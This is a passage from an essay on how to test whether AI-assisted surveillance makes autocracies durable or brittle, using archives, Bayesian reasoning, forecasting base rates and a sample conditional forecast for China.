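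The archives are also a biased sample, because regimes that survive usually keep theirs closed. Information may have saved the surviving autocracies if they knew much more than Bulgaria did, but it probably made little difference if they knew no more. Dimitrov tried to reduce this problem by collecting comparable Chinese documents from libraries in the United States, China and Hong Kong. But when his interviewer asked what had happened in China in November 2022, he said he might be able to answer in five, ten or 15 years.

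Even open archives leave some questions unanswered. A quarter of a century after the revolution, Gieseke (2015) still found it puzzling that East Germany's "silent majority" kept quiet for so long and then turned so decisively against the regime.

### "Not yet" and "not good enough"

As long as the brittle camp sets no deadline, it can explain away any autocracy's survival by saying the regime has not collapsed yet. The durable camp can likewise blame any collapse on AI that was not yet good enough, if it never says how good the AI has to be. Either reply may be true. Someone who said "not yet" about East Germany in 1988 would have been right, because the regime fell the next year.

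Both camps could commit to predictions in advance. Suppose the brittle camp says that a severe shock has a 30% chance of toppling an AI autocracy, and the durable camp says 5%. If five such regimes each survive a severe shock, the chance of that result is 17% on the brittle view and 77% on the durable one. A reader who initially thought the two views equally likely should then give the durable view a probability of 82%. The two sides also have to define "severe" and rate each country's AI beforehand. Otherwise, the brittle camp could call any shock that a regime survives mild, and the durable camp could lower a country's AI rating after its regime collapses.

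Even with these commitments, one collapse is much stronger evidence than one year without a collapse. A single collapse would refute the claim that AI autocracies can't fall, but no finite period without one could prove it. By the rule of three, supporting even the weaker claim that AI cuts the yearly risk of collapse to 0.1% would take about 3,000 years of rule without a collapse.

The imbalance is smaller for more moderate claims. Suppose the yearly risk of collapse is 2% on the durable view and 4% on the brittle one. A collapse is then twice as likely on the brittle view, so seeing one would raise a reader's confidence in that view from 50% to 67%. About 34 quiet years would cancel that out. Under the severe-shock figures above, a collapse is stronger evidence, but about six survived shocks would cancel it. Surviving a shock is therefore much stronger evidence for the durable view than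 a quiet year is.

### How well can anyone forecast a regime's fall?

In 2010 members of the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the American government, published a model that could forecast instability in a country two years ahead with more than 80% accuracy. It used only a few facts about each country, such as its type of government and its infant mortality. But it was designed to forecast civil wars and the breakdown of democracies, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast the fall of an autocracy.

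Because instability is rare, most of such a model's warnings will also be false alarms. If instability begins in 2% of 160 countries each year, a model that correctly classifies 80% of the countries that become unstable and 80% of those that stay stable will flag about 34 countries. Two or three of those will become unstable. The list can help a diplomat decide where to look, but it is weak evidence that any one government is about to fall.

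Michael Ward and Andreas Beger forecast irregular changes of leader, such as those that follow coups and uprisings. They and Cassy Dorff counted 45 cases over 13 years, which implies a risk of about 1% per country every six months. A country with a forecast risk of 10% faces ten times the average risk, but its leader will probably still be in office six months later. We can judge such forecasts only in large batches, by checking whether about a tenth of the countries given a 10% risk lose their leaders this way. Many irregular changes of leader also leave the regime in place.

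Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open collect probabilities from many people and score them once the outcome is known. Someone who used only the base rate, giving each of the 92 autocracies a 4% chance of collapsing within a year, could expect an average squared error of about 0.04, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A forecaster would have to score below 0.04 to show any skill. At that base rate, fewer than four autocracies would collapse each year, so ten years of forecasts would include fewer than 40 collapses on which to test that skill.

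### A forecast that one side could lose

Both camps would do better to agree on a dated forecast that applies only if a particular shock occurs. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Part of the forecast | Example |
|---|---|
| Country and period | China, January 2027 to December 2031 |
| Shock | Banks in at least ten provinces block withdrawals by at least five million people for 30 days |
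| Quality of AI | Independent reviewers rate the police AI in most large cities as strong before the shock, and nobody may change the rating later |
| Measure | Number of cities where at least 1,000 people protest over the frozen savings within 60 days |
| Threshold | Ten cities |
| Chance of reaching the threshold | 15% on the durable view, 60% on the brittle view |
| If ten or more cities protest | The durable camp concedes that strong AI failed to contain a national grievance |
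| If fewer than ten do | The brittle camp concedes that the state contained a severe shock |

Someone who initially gave the durable view a 50% chance should lower that to 20% if protesters reach the threshold and raise it to 68% if they don't. If the banks never block withdrawals on that scale, the forecast lapses and nobody gets credit for it.

The two sides should also agree beforehand on how much censorship would make a low protest count meaningless. Someone who thinks AI makes no difference might expect the same 60% chance of reaching the threshold, so a wave of protests would not show that AI had made China brittle. To test that, the forecast would also have to compare cities with and without strong police AI.

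Forecasts can also change what they predict, as Kuran points out. An announcement that a country is ready for revolution might start one or lead the government to prevent it. Forecasters who worry about this could leave a sealed, dated forecast with a third party and publish it after the deadline.

The two camps could also predict what the state's files will show if they ever become public. For example, the durable camp might expect that police had specific warnings of at least half of the large protests a day or more in advance, while the brittle camp might expect fewer than a fifth.

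### When each kind of evidence becomes available

| When | What researchers can check |
|---|---|
| Now | The size and spread of recorded protests, concealed answers in surveys, swings in budgets, delays in correcting failed policies, how long newly promoted generals keep their posts |
| After a severe shock | Whether one demand spreads across the country, whether cities with more AI stay calmer, who carries out the violence and who refuses, whether the regime falls |
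| From archives or leaks | The state's forecasts of unrest, what the ruler read, which reports officials falsified or held back, how each purge began |

Collapse rates belong in both of the first two rows because anyone can record collapses as they happen, but comparing the rates would probably take decades. The items in the last row are the most direct evidence of whether AI helps a ruler understand the country, but outsiders have the least control over when they will see them.

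Future archives may also be less informative than East Germany's. Münkel could trace what Honecker saw because the Stasi's paper reports carried distribution lists and his handwritten marks. A ruler who glances at a dashboard may leave no such trace unless the system records who opened which page. If engineers overwrite a model each time they retrain it, historians will not be able to rerun the earlier version to see what it would have predicted the week before the regime fell.
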